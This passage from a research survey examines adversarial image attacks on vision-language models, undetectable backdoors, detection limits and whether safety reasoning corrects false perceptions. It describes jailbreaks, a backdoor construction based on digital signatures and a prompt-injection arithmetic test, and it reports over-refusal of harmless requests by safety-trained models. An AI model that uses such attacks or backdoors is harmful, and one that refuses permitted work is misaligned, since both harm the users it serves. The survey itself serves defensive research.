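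At a perturbation budget of 4/255, 38% of attacks achieved a complete replacement. Another 42% were partial, meaning the model confirmed the target but named something else as the main object or still reported the source. At 16/255, complete replacements rose to 72%.

Details of the source survived even in complete replacements. When the researchers altered a photograph of a dog to match a cat, the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's picture. When they altered a film clip to match a video of somebody peeling potatoes, the model described a woman peeling something, but kept the film's outdoor setting and watermark. The researchers call this semantic fusion because the language model merges content from two pictures into one coherent scene.

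Semantic fusion gives little reason to hope that models will notice a forgery. The model had evidence from two incompatible pictures but produced a plausible story without mentioning a conflict. The surviving details in these examples also came mostly from the background, and a model can't tell from stone steps that the animal was a dog. The test questions called for short answers or plain descriptions, so the results don't show whether a model that reasons at length about safety would notice the mismatch. A single AI judge scored the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ones.

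Attackers without this kind of access probably leave more of the original image's information intact. A CLIP encoder produces a class token, which summarises the whole image, and a vector for each patch. *VEAttack* (2025) points out that several established attacks compute their perturbations on the class token, whereas the language model usually receives the patch vectors. Such attacks change the language model's input only indirectly.

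An attack can also stop a model from recognising an object without making it see the attacker's target instead. For comparison, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar adapted an older attack that aims at the encoder's output before the projector. It made Qwen3-VL's answers uncertain but did not move them towards the target. At 16/255, the model denied seeing the source object in 31% of photographs and named the target in fewer than 1%.

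### Weighing the picture against the context

Evidence from outside the image can outweigh a false perception, but only if the reasoner allows for the possibility that the perception is false. Take the acne drug Roaccutane, which the ETH Zurich researchers disguised as a supplement for pregnant women. Suppose a pregnant patient mentions that a dermatologist prescribed the medicine, and that this makes the dangerous drug 20 times as likely as the supplement before the model considers the photograph. The photograph looks like the supplement. Suppose an honest photograph is 1,000 times as likely to look that way if it does show the supplement. The odds of danger are then:

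20 × 1/1000 = 0.02

This is a probability of about 2%. Now allow a 10% chance that somebody tampered with the photograph, and assume that a tampered photograph looks like the supplement whatever it really shows. In that case z carries no information about the true drug. The calculation becomes:

odds of danger = 20 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 2.02

The probability of danger is now about 67%. The probability that the photograph was tampered with also rises, from 10% to about 70%, because the prescription and the picture conflict, and tampering explains that conflict better than an ordinary encoder error does.

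Counting cases makes the result easier to follow. Imagine 21,000 patients with the same story, 20,000 of whom hold the dangerous drug.

| | Dangerous drug | Supplement | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Photographs that look like the supplement, if nobody tampers | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Photographs that look like the supplement, if attackers tamper with 10% | 2,018 | 1,000 | 67% |

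The numbers are invented. The result assumes that untampered photographs of the supplement always look like the supplement, that the context and the photograph are independent once the drug is known, and that the attacker cannot control what the patient writes. Tampering with photographs of the supplement as well would not change the result, since they look like the supplement anyway.

The probability of danger depends heavily on the assumption that every attacker chooses this particular disguise. If attackers spread their efforts evenly over ten harmless products, it falls to about 19%. It depends just as much on how often tampering occurs. The probability is about 18% at a tampering rate of 1%, and about 4% at a rate of 0.1%.

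If a reasoner assumes a 10% tampering rate when nobody is tampering, it overestimates the danger. It assigns a 67% chance of danger to each of the 1,020 photographs that look like the supplement, even though 1,000 of them do show it. When the context is neutral, so that the two drugs start out equally likely, an untampered photograph of the supplement should leave a 0.1% chance of danger, but the reasoner still arrives at about 9%. If the policy called for a warning at 5%, the model would warn about every untampered photograph of the supplement.

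A sensible rate would depend on where the picture came from. A photograph that a patient just took in her kitchen deserves less suspicion than one from an anonymous post. To use the calculation, a model would have to estimate reasonably well how often its perception fails, which is a different skill from stating its confidence in an answer.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Suspicion would do much less harm if the model could tell which images somebody had altered, because it could then be suspicious of only those. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that makes such detection less likely.

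A classifier is robust on an image x at distance ε if it correctly labels x and every altered image within ε of it. A detector can also reject an image instead of labelling it. The detector is robust on x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

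Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the attacker has changed x into x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

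The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but x′ can't be far from x:

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier returns the right answer. The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although that detector may reject more unaltered images.

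The main caveat is that the resulting classifier is computationally inefficient. Its second step searches an enormous set of images, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't give a practical way to correct perturbed images, and it doesn't rule out a detector that works well while efficient classifiers remain fragile. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. His construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power.

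Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. If a detector handles perturbations of 8/255 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the theorem implies an inefficient classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. The best known classifier trained on the same data reached about 79% at 4/255. He examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

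Detectors still perform much worse against attacks adapted to them than against fixed attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, trained a detector on the statistical traces that attacks leave in CLIP embeddings. It usually scored above 95% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but its average fell to between 79% and 84% when the attacks were designed to account for the detector.

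A chain of thought that flags altered images is a detector in Tramèr's sense. If it caught every perturbation up to 8/255 without rejecting unaltered images, it would imply a classifier robust to perturbations up to 4/255. That would be a major advance in computer vision, so any claim of such detection needs testing against adaptive attacks. Even a detector this good wouldn't give the model a way to recover the truth, because the implied classifier works by running the detector on countless nearby images, and a chain of thought usually has the representation of only one.

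The theorem concerns the worst perturbation within a fixed distance, so a detector that catches only the attacks people commonly use can still be useful. The theorem doesn't cover stickers and other visible patches, because their size is not a distance in the sense the proof requires. It also assumes that the image is the only evidence, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from the dermatologist's prescription.

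### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who alters the model instead of the image can get stronger guarantees. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction, both relying on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice.

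The first kind uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and can be checked by anyone with a public key. The company treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. It adds a small network to the classifier that checks the signature and overrides the normal output if the signature is valid. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal an input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ. The construction works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checking network from a client who can inspect the weights.

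The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from a client who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the company draws at random and then leaves fixed. The company follows the agreed training procedure but draws these weights from a specially designed distribution. To tell this distribution from genuine randomness, the client would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or, in another version, a statistical problem called sparse PCA. The trigger is less secure than a signature because the company activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, and anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key.

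Neither construction can be used as is to attack a modern vision encoder. The first adds a mechanism that is visible in the weights, and the second covers only very simple networks. Developers normally start a deep network from random weights and train all of it, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden backdoor would survive that training.

The signature construction still matters for deliberation because it could remove the imperfections that other attacks leave in z. It does not require the output to be a label, so an encoder with a similar checking network could recognise a signed photograph of Roaccutane and return exactly f(t), the representation of a genuine supplement. z would then contain no trace of the real drug for the chain of thought to use. Earlier attacks produce approximate matches because it is hard to compute a good perturbation or retrain an encoder,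 and a purpose-built encoder would avoid this difficulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The client adds random noise to the input several times and averages the classifier's outputs, which makes the result nearly the same for inputs that are close together. This neutralises a trigger much smaller than the noise. More noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the client will use can design a larger or more noise-resistant trigger.

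Later work suggests that attackers need direct control over the model to get such guarantees. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. These attackers can install only rules that ordinary training can teach the model, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn those rules the same way.

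Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules of the same form. For the easy rule, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. For the hard rule, both performed at chance. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which may be difficult to obtain.

The result does not cover attackers who write the weights themselves. As Kaneko reports, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a setting in 2025 in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly and the defender must flag triggered inputs as they arrive. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. They also proved, under a cryptographic assumption about hiding how programs work, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits.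 A backdoored encoder from an untrusted publisher is closer to this setting than to data poisoning.

### Does the language model overrule a corrupted image?

The limits so far apply to any reasoner working from z. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that in an existing model, attacks corrupt the vision encoder to a similar degree whether or not they succeed, and the language model then determines the outcome. If so, language models would already have some ability to overrule a false perception, and deliberation might strengthen it.

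The researchers attacked 200 photographs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They wanted the model to caption each one "A coconut.", which fitted none of them. The attack had two stages of 500 steps each. The first pulled the encoder's representation towards the target without using any text. The second refined the perturbation while feeding the model the correct earlier words of the caption, a technique called teacher forcing.

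The researchers then let the model describe each image freely and sorted the images into three groups. In the 38 susceptible images, the first stage's loss, a measure of its remaining error, fell below 0.5 and the model mentioned a coconut. In the 9 gap images, the loss fell below 0.5 but the model didn't mention one. In the other 153, which they call resistant, the loss stayed at 0.5 or above. Simple image statistics such as texture barely predicted how far the loss would fall.

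To follow the attack through the model, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate vector into a ranking of all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. They compared the rank of "coconut" for the clean and attacked versions of each image.

| Group | Images | Change in rank at the projector | Change in rank at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | 5,724 places closer to the top | 3,754 places closer |
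| Gap | 9 | 2,274 places closer | 3,232 places closer |
| Resistant | 153, of which 50 measured | 3,619 places closer | 1,580 places further away |

At the projector, the target rose in rank in every group. In the resistant images, it later fell below its rank for the clean image, and the reversal occurred around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model amplifies the false signal in susceptible images and suppresses it in resistant ones.

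The data support this conclusion only weakly, partly because of how the researchers defined the groups. The resistant images are by definition those on which the attack on the encoder did worse, so the groups differed before the language model received anything. At the projector, the target also moved more than 1.5 times as far in the susceptible images as in the resistant ones, so it is hard to call the corruption similar. A simple classifier could separate the two groups using the projector's output, with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers acknowledge that this score is partly circular, since the loss that defines the groups comes from the same representation.

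The gap images are a better test, because the attack on the encoder met the same threshold as in the susceptible images but the model didn't mention a coconut. There are only nine of them, compared with 38 in which the false content reached the output. They show no suppression either, since "coconut" rose 3,232 places, nearly as many as in the susceptible images. The shift grew between the projector and the final layer only in the gap group, so "amplified" describes this group best, even though the model never mentioned the target.

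Another result points to a measurement error. Arokiaraj and colleagues report that once the caption begins with "A", the token "coconut" ranks exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. They call this an architectural constant, but the visual tokens are part of the model's context, so 200 different photographs should produce at least slightly different rankings. An identical rank would be easier to explain if the image never reached that calculation, for example because of a bug.

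The constant rank also conflicts with the observation that motivated the study, that the teacher-forced loss falls almost to zero while the free description stays correct. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least ln 3,488, or about 8.2, and the average over the caption's three tokens is at least 2.7. The loss therefore can't be near zero for the same caption and image.

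The study is also correlational, as the researchers say, and covers one model and one target phrase. Showing that the language model causes the outcome would take an intervention such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Arokiaraj and colleagues could not get activation patching to work on their model.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) also used patching, but on images without adversarial perturbations. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, they showed ten models pictures of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Models that wrongly answered "yellow" had usually encoded the blue about as strongly as models that answered correctly, so in these cases the language model did override accurate visual information. The researchers then ran nine of the models on the blue banana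 and replaced their activations partway through the language model with those from a yellow one. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the activations at image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text positions had almost none.

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports an even larger effect where the encoder's output enters the language model. In a test on directions such as left and right, restoring the encoder's complete output from a clean run recovered 98% to 100% of the clean answer. This is expected if the runs differed only in their images, because the language model then receives its original input again. The result confirms that a false z is enough to change the answer, but it doesn't show that a language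 model can correct a false z.

Patching experiments also give reason for caution about Arokiaraj and colleagues' logit-lens results. In *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), the middle layers of three models encoded correct answers that the models didn't output. Standard patching of those layers didn't correct the outputs, so the models apparently didn't use the signal that researchers could read there. The reversal around layers 15 to 18 in *Corrupted but Correct* could likewise be readable without affecting the output.

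A simpler explanation for the resistant images is that the attack left enough of the true content in z for the model to describe the picture correctly. The choice of a coconut as the target may have helped the model, because a coconut did not fit the rest of the scene in any photograph. An attacker who disguises one medicine as another picks a target that fits the scene, so the language model would have less reason to reject it.

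## Do unsafe answers come from wrong seeing or wrong judging?

A model can give a dangerous answer about a photograph of poison even when nobody has tampered with the image. It may mistake the poison for juice, or it may recognise the poison and still fail to warn a parent. Deliberative alignment should mainly help in the second case. To find out how often each mistake occurs, researchers replace the image with a correct description, ask the model directly what the image shows, or read its chain of thought and label where it went wrong.

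### Replacing the image with words

If a model fails with an image but succeeds with an accurate description of it, it probably had trouble getting the facts from the image. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes described the images in visual reasoning problems, and a small text-only reasoning model from DeepSeek answered the questions from those descriptions. The reasoning model stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 66.1% with descriptions from the smallest Qwen model to 75.3% with those from the largest.

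The weakness of this method is that whoever writes the description has to decide what to mention. Tu and colleagues' captioner receives both the question and the image, so a larger captioner may work out part of the answer while choosing what to describe. The problem is worse for safety, because a photograph of a kitchen contains hundreds of facts, and a captioner that picks out the bleach next to the ammonia has already done much of the judging.

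### Asking what the image shows

A perception probe is a direct question about one fact in an image, such as which angle measures 50 degrees. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, combined probes with descriptions in a benchmark called MATHLENS. They started from formal lists of the facts in 926 geometry problems. From each list they produced a diagram, an equivalent description in words, and about seven probes. When a model fails to solve a problem from its diagram, the other results show what kind of failure it was:

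| Probes about the diagram | Same problem in words | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Solved | Perception error |
| Passed | Failed | Reasoning error |
| Failed | Failed | Both |
| Passed | Solved | Multimodal-specific error |

In the last row, the model can read the facts from the diagram and solve the problem from those facts, but it can't do both together. Chung and colleagues define this category as the errors that the other tests don't explain, so it may include visual difficulties that the probes don't cover, such as finding the relevant lines in the diagram. They found that reinforcement learning on visual problems reduced both perception and reasoning errors, but many of the affected problems moved into the multimodal-specific category instead of being solved.

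A safety failure can follow the same pattern. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether a picture contains a gun. It refuses a request that mentions the gun in text, but complies when the gun appears only in the picture. Replacing the image with words would suggest a perception error, because the model then refuses. A probe would suggest that perception is fine. Neither test alone would show that the model had failed to use what it perceived.

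Probes also measure more than perception. A direct question directs the model to the relevant part of the image, which an ordinary request does not. Chung and colleagues found that training on text alone raised probe scores, and they argue that this was partly because the models learned to reconsider their first impressions.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits maths and logic problems into steps that require the image and steps that do not. Models scored about 20% lower on the visual steps, and those scores correlated more closely with success on the whole problem than scores on the other steps did. But the visual steps include judging whether two shapes are similar, so a wrong answer may come from faulty reasoning about a correctly perceived shape.

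### Labelling errors in the chain of thought

The most widely quoted figures come from people reading what the model wrote. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct final answers. They then sorted 200 of its wrong answers from four benchmarks by hand into errors of perception, reasoning, calculation and consistency, and found that 67% were errors of perception. In one case, the model attached the label x to the wrong side of a figure and reasoned from there. On MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images, Tu and colleagues attribute 51.3% of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors to perception.

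These shares describe particular models on particular tests, and they also depend on how well the model reasons. A model that makes 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors has a perception share of 50%. If training removes half the reasoning errors, the share rises to 67%, although the model perceives no better than before.

A single label can also hide a second mistake. If a model misreads a diagram and then applies the wrong theorem, fixing the misreading won't make the answer correct. The labels depend on the model writing down what it perceived, so a fact missing from the text may still have been available to the model.

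In response to their finding, Wang and colleagues developed PAPO, a training method that favours answers whose probability depends on the image. It measures this dependence by hiding a large part of the picture and comparing the model's predictions with and without the hidden part. Perception errors fell by 30.5%, which suggests that the model had not been making full use of its visual information under standard training.

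### Hazards that models notice but don't act on

A safety hazard may appear in an image without any hint in the question, whereas a maths question usually tells the model what to look for. In a pilot test by Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*), a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harmful element, but only 53.3% of the time when the element appeared in the image.

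They then read 200 unsafe responses by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 100 from each of two benchmarks. In 37%, the model showed no sign of noticing the hazard. In one of these, it gave general tips for getting a message across under pressure and never mentioned that the woman in the picture was holding a gun. In the other 63%, the model responded to the hazard but did not recognise it as a safety matter. For example, when a user asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", the model pointed out that the item was a firearm and then explained how to swap them.

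A model that names the firearm has perceived it, so the 63% can be classed as failures of judgement with fair confidence. The 37% are harder to classify because the model may have perceived some of those hazards without mentioning them. Xiao and colleagues judged awareness from the responses and did not test perception separately.

Their measurements inside the model support the view that hazards in images often fail to trigger a refusal. In the layers most closely linked to refusing, harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to the text. When the hazard was in the image and the model failed, the visual tokens showing it received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable because images contain many more tokens than short requests do. The researchers found stronger evidence when they made the model more likely to refuse by adding a signal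 extracted from requests with harmful text, which shows that the model already had a way of refusing that the image had not triggered.

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark called MSSBench, which pairs each question with a safe and an unsafe picture. For example, "How do I run faster?" is harmless in a park but not beside a cliff. On the benchmark's chat questions, Qwen3-VL-32B responded correctly to 95.3% of the safe cases and 12.8% of the unsafe ones. When the researchers replaced every picture with a blank, the scores were 95.4% and 13.4%. The model's decisions to refuse or comply evidently depended very little on the picture.

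SafeCoDe adjusts the model's word probabilities as the model writes. It compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a noisy copy, and strengthens the words that the real image makes more likely. A second model judges whether the request is safe in that scene, and SafeCoDe raises or lowers the probability of refusal words accordingly. SafeCoDe increased the share of unsafe chat cases that Qwen3-VL-32B handled correctly, but only to 37.0%.

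Removing the second model left that score unchanged at 37.3%, so the gain in chat came from the comparison with the noisy copy, which supplies no new information about the scene. In at least some of the original failures, the representation must therefore have contained evidence of the hazard that the model did not use. The effect varied by model. The comparison alone raised the score on unsafe chat cases from 2.5% to 19.2% on LLaVA-1.6-7B, but only from 7.3% to 9.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

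Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect. When Liu and colleagues prompted the models for a chain of thought and aggregated the results, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on unsafe chat cases rose only to 14.1%, and overall accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on all four models they tested. The prompts did not teach the models a safety policy, so these results don't rule out a benefit from deliberation.

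### Judging from the true facts

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests perception and judgement separately on safety problems. Each of its 1,196 scenarios combines an image, a sound recording and a line of text, and the model has to decide whether the situation is safe. The researchers wrote down the conditions that determine each verdict, then made a safe version of each unsafe scenario by changing one or two of those conditions.

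They first used GPT-4o to check how many of these conditions appeared in the models' reasoning. On average, 21% to 46% of them did, depending on the model and the type of harm. Models tended to describe the scene in general terms, such as "professional office setting", and leave out the detail that mattered, such as an interview that ended abruptly. Luong and colleagues treat this as a perception problem, but a model might perceive the abrupt ending and still leave it out of its reasoning. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was also only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

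Luong and colleagues then gave three models the true conditions and asked for a verdict. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without this information. The averages and the figures for safe scenes combine the scores the researchers give for each type of harm with the changes they report.

| Model | Unsafe scenes | Safe scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.7% → 99.8% | 58% → 41% | 64% → 71% |
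| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 56.4% → 98.3% | 73% → 27% | 65% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.6% → 98.6% | 68% → 31% | 55% → 65% |

Correct facts made the models much more likely to call a scene unsafe but only modestly better at telling safe scenes from dangerous ones. The results on unsafe scenes alone therefore can't show that perception was almost the whole problem, because a model could score 100% on those scenes by calling everything unsafe. These models came close to doing so, wrongly flagging between 59% and 73% of the safe scenes when given the true facts. Average accuracy rose by six or seven points for Gemini and by about nine for the larger Qwen model, and it fell slightly for the smaller one.

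Nearly all the mistakes that remained were false alarms. Better judgement could prevent them, because the models had the facts they needed.

### Reasoning models and safety

There is only weak evidence that models that reason before they answer are safer, as we might expect if many safety failures come from poor judgement. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 vision-language models on a set of safety benchmarks. The reasoning models had an average safety rate of 0.563, against 0.538 for the others. This difference of 0.025 could easily come from other differences between the models, since the comparison was not between the same models with and without reasoning, and the gap between the best and worst performers was about 0.33.

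*DeepSight* suggests that the advantage comes from reasoning letting a model check the text against the image, but the comparison doesn't test this. On text-only benchmarks, reasoning models did worse than the other models in two of six safety categories, scoring 0.63 against 0.69 on resistance to attacks on the model itself and 0.68 against 0.76 in specialised fields.

Training a model to reason can also weaken its earlier safety training. The Think-in-Safety paper calls this "safety alignment collapse" and introduces a set of training examples meant to repair the damage. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision, two models trained to reason about images, gave harmful answers to about 60% of jailbreak attempts.

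### Training models to reason about safety

Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align both fine-tune a model on safety reasoning written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues argue that this also passes on the stronger model's habits of refusing. In their alternative, Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA), the model writes its own training examples in three steps:

1. The model receives an unsafe request with a short safety instruction and writes a first chain of thought.
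2. It revises this reasoning with the help of a prompt that directs it to the relevant harm.
3. It writes a final answer based on the revised reasoning, with a further prompt that guides the decision.

For safe requests, the model answers without guidance. The researchers then fine-tune it on the results. The table compares the methods on LLaVA-CoT and includes VLGuard as an example of safety training without written reasoning.

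| Safety training | Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| SGSA | 1.7% | 55.9% |

SGSA has the best balance here, but it still refused more than half of the harmless requests, which come from benchmarks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. On R1-OneVision, it refused fewer harmless requests than Think-in-Safety, but slightly more jailbreaks succeeded.

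In some of these refusals, the model perceives the image correctly but judges the request poorly. In one example, a user shows a picture of people playing basketball and asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. The model trained on Think-in-Safety writes in its chain of thought that the picture suggests the basketball meaning. It then writes that safety rules require it to avoid ambiguity, and refuses.

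Better reasoning doesn't guarantee a better answer. In one study, 29.9% of jailbreaks still succeeded when the training examples were built with guidance for the reasoning but not for the final decision. Adding guidance for the decision reduced this to 1.7%. A model can identify the harm in its chain of thought and still give the harmful answer, so a method that labels errors only in the reasoning would miss some failures.

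Yousaf and colleagues' main experiments use jailbreaks rather than adversarially perturbed images. In FigStep, for instance, the attacker writes a harmful instruction as text inside the picture, and the attack depends on the model reading it correctly. SGSA's low attack success rate is therefore evidence of better judgement, not of resistance to misperception.

### How many failures could better deliberation prevent?

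In 63% of failures, Xiao and colleagues' model responded to the hazard without treating it as one. This is the best available estimate of the share of failures on ordinary safety requests that come from wrong judging. A model that applied its specification properly could have avoided those answers, and perhaps some of the remaining 37%. The estimate comes from one fairly small model and two benchmarks, so the share for current commercial models could be quite different. On the maths benchmarks, between a third and a half of the errors came from something other than perception, and some of those were arithmetic slips that a safety policy would not prevent.

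None of these shares carries over to attacks, because they describe errors on unaltered images. Suppose a model receives 1,000 photographs of hazards and gives 200 unsafe answers, 126 of them (63%) through poor judgement. An attacker then disguises half of the photographs so that the model perceives only harmless things in them. The model gives 500 unsafe answers about the disguised photographs and, at the old rate, 100 about the rest. Poor judgement now accounts for 63 of 600 failures, or about 10%, even though the model's judgement has not changed. Perfect deliberation would have prevented most of the original failures, but it would leave at least 500 of the new ones unless it could also detect or correct the false perception.

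## Does longer reasoning correct a false perception?

In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they think longer. Longer reasoning defeated many attacks written in text, but it helped much less when the attacker had altered an image. Later experiments on chatbots and robots suggest why, although few separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models.

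### Text attacks and image attacks

Zaremba and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without first training them to resist such attacks. In a typical test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. One method filled the space with examples that all gave 42 as the answer. In another, a second language model wrote up to 25 attacks, using each failure to improve the next attempt. As the models used more compute for reasoning, the success rate of these attacks usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

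Longer reasoning didn't help when the policy was ambiguous, because an attacker could reword a forbidden request until it was unclear whether answering it broke the rules. In the tests where reasoning worked well, the rule was clear, and the model was given both the problem and the attacker's text.

For images, Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures on Attack-Bard, a collection of altered photographs. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) made such images to attack Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They altered each photograph, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to move its representation in three public encoders as far as possible from the original. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong object counted as a success. Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of 100 altered photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4V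 got it wrong in 45% of the same photographs, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%.

Microsoft's Bing Chat misidentified 26% of the altered photographs and refused to describe another 30% because it found noise in them. It refused only 1% of the unaltered photographs. So a commercial system could detect some crude perturbations in 2023, though the test doesn't show whether the language model or a separate filter detected the noise. The attackers also had not tried to evade such a check.

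Zaremba and colleagues gave o1 a list of possible labels and asked it to pick the right one for each image. They report that more reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on Attack-Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that the improvement was small. The attack success rate started at about 46% and levelled off at about 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested.

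Both descriptions fit the data. Attack-Bard has only 200 images, so a fall of seven percentage points is about 14 images. If each rate came from a single independent run, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, and chance alone could explain the fall. But the steady trend across several levels of reasoning makes chance less likely.

It is harder to tell whether the reasoning counteracted the attack or just made o1 better at labelling pictures. The label set for these images includes both the African crocodile and the American alligator, which a model could confuse without any attack. More reasoning also improved o1's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the images. A fairer measure of resistance subtracts that general improvement:

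(attacked accuracy, long − attacked accuracy, short) − (clean accuracy, long − clean accuracy, short)

With longer reasoning, accuracy on attacked images in Attack-Bard rose from about 54% to 61%. If accuracy on clean images had also risen, from 85% to 89% (invented figures), only three of the seven points would reflect greater resistance to the attack.

Two features of the test should have made it relatively easy for o1. The prompts directed the model's attention to robustness, unlike those in the researchers' text experiments. The attack was also untargeted, meaning it was not designed to make o1 mistake an image for something specific.

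### Why the text results don't carry over

When an attacker disguises a photograph of poison as juice, the model still meets the first three of Zaremba and colleagues' four conditions for a safe response. It can tell the photograph from the parent's question, and it knows what the specification requires. It fails the last condition, applying the specification to the specific instance, because it applies the specification to a bottle of juice that doesn't exist.

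This is also the condition in which Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker's words stay in the model's context, so the model can reread them. In one chain of thought, the model considers answering 42, as the planted text demands, then recalls that the text is inside the markers and gives the correct product. The context contained everything the model needed to work out what the attacker was doing. If the model's representation of a disguised photograph describes juice, the model has no such opportunity.

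The researchers were most concerned with inputs unlike anything in the model's training, since attackers tend to produce them. But a good disguise makes an unusual and dangerous case look ordinary to the model, which is then likely to handle it like any other ordinary case.

McDonald and colleagues demonstrated the problem by splitting the task between two models. LLaVA described the Attack-Bard images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from each description, using either little reasoning or up to 16,000 tokens of it. LLaVA described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude labelled it "seashore" at both levels of reasoning. Across the attacked images, extra reasoning did not improve accuracy when the descriptions came from LLaVA. The test is harsher than normal use because Claude had only a short description, whereas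 a vision-language model keeps the visual tokens while it reasons. McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that longer reasoning helps once developers have hardened the encoder.

### When the attack targets the reasoning

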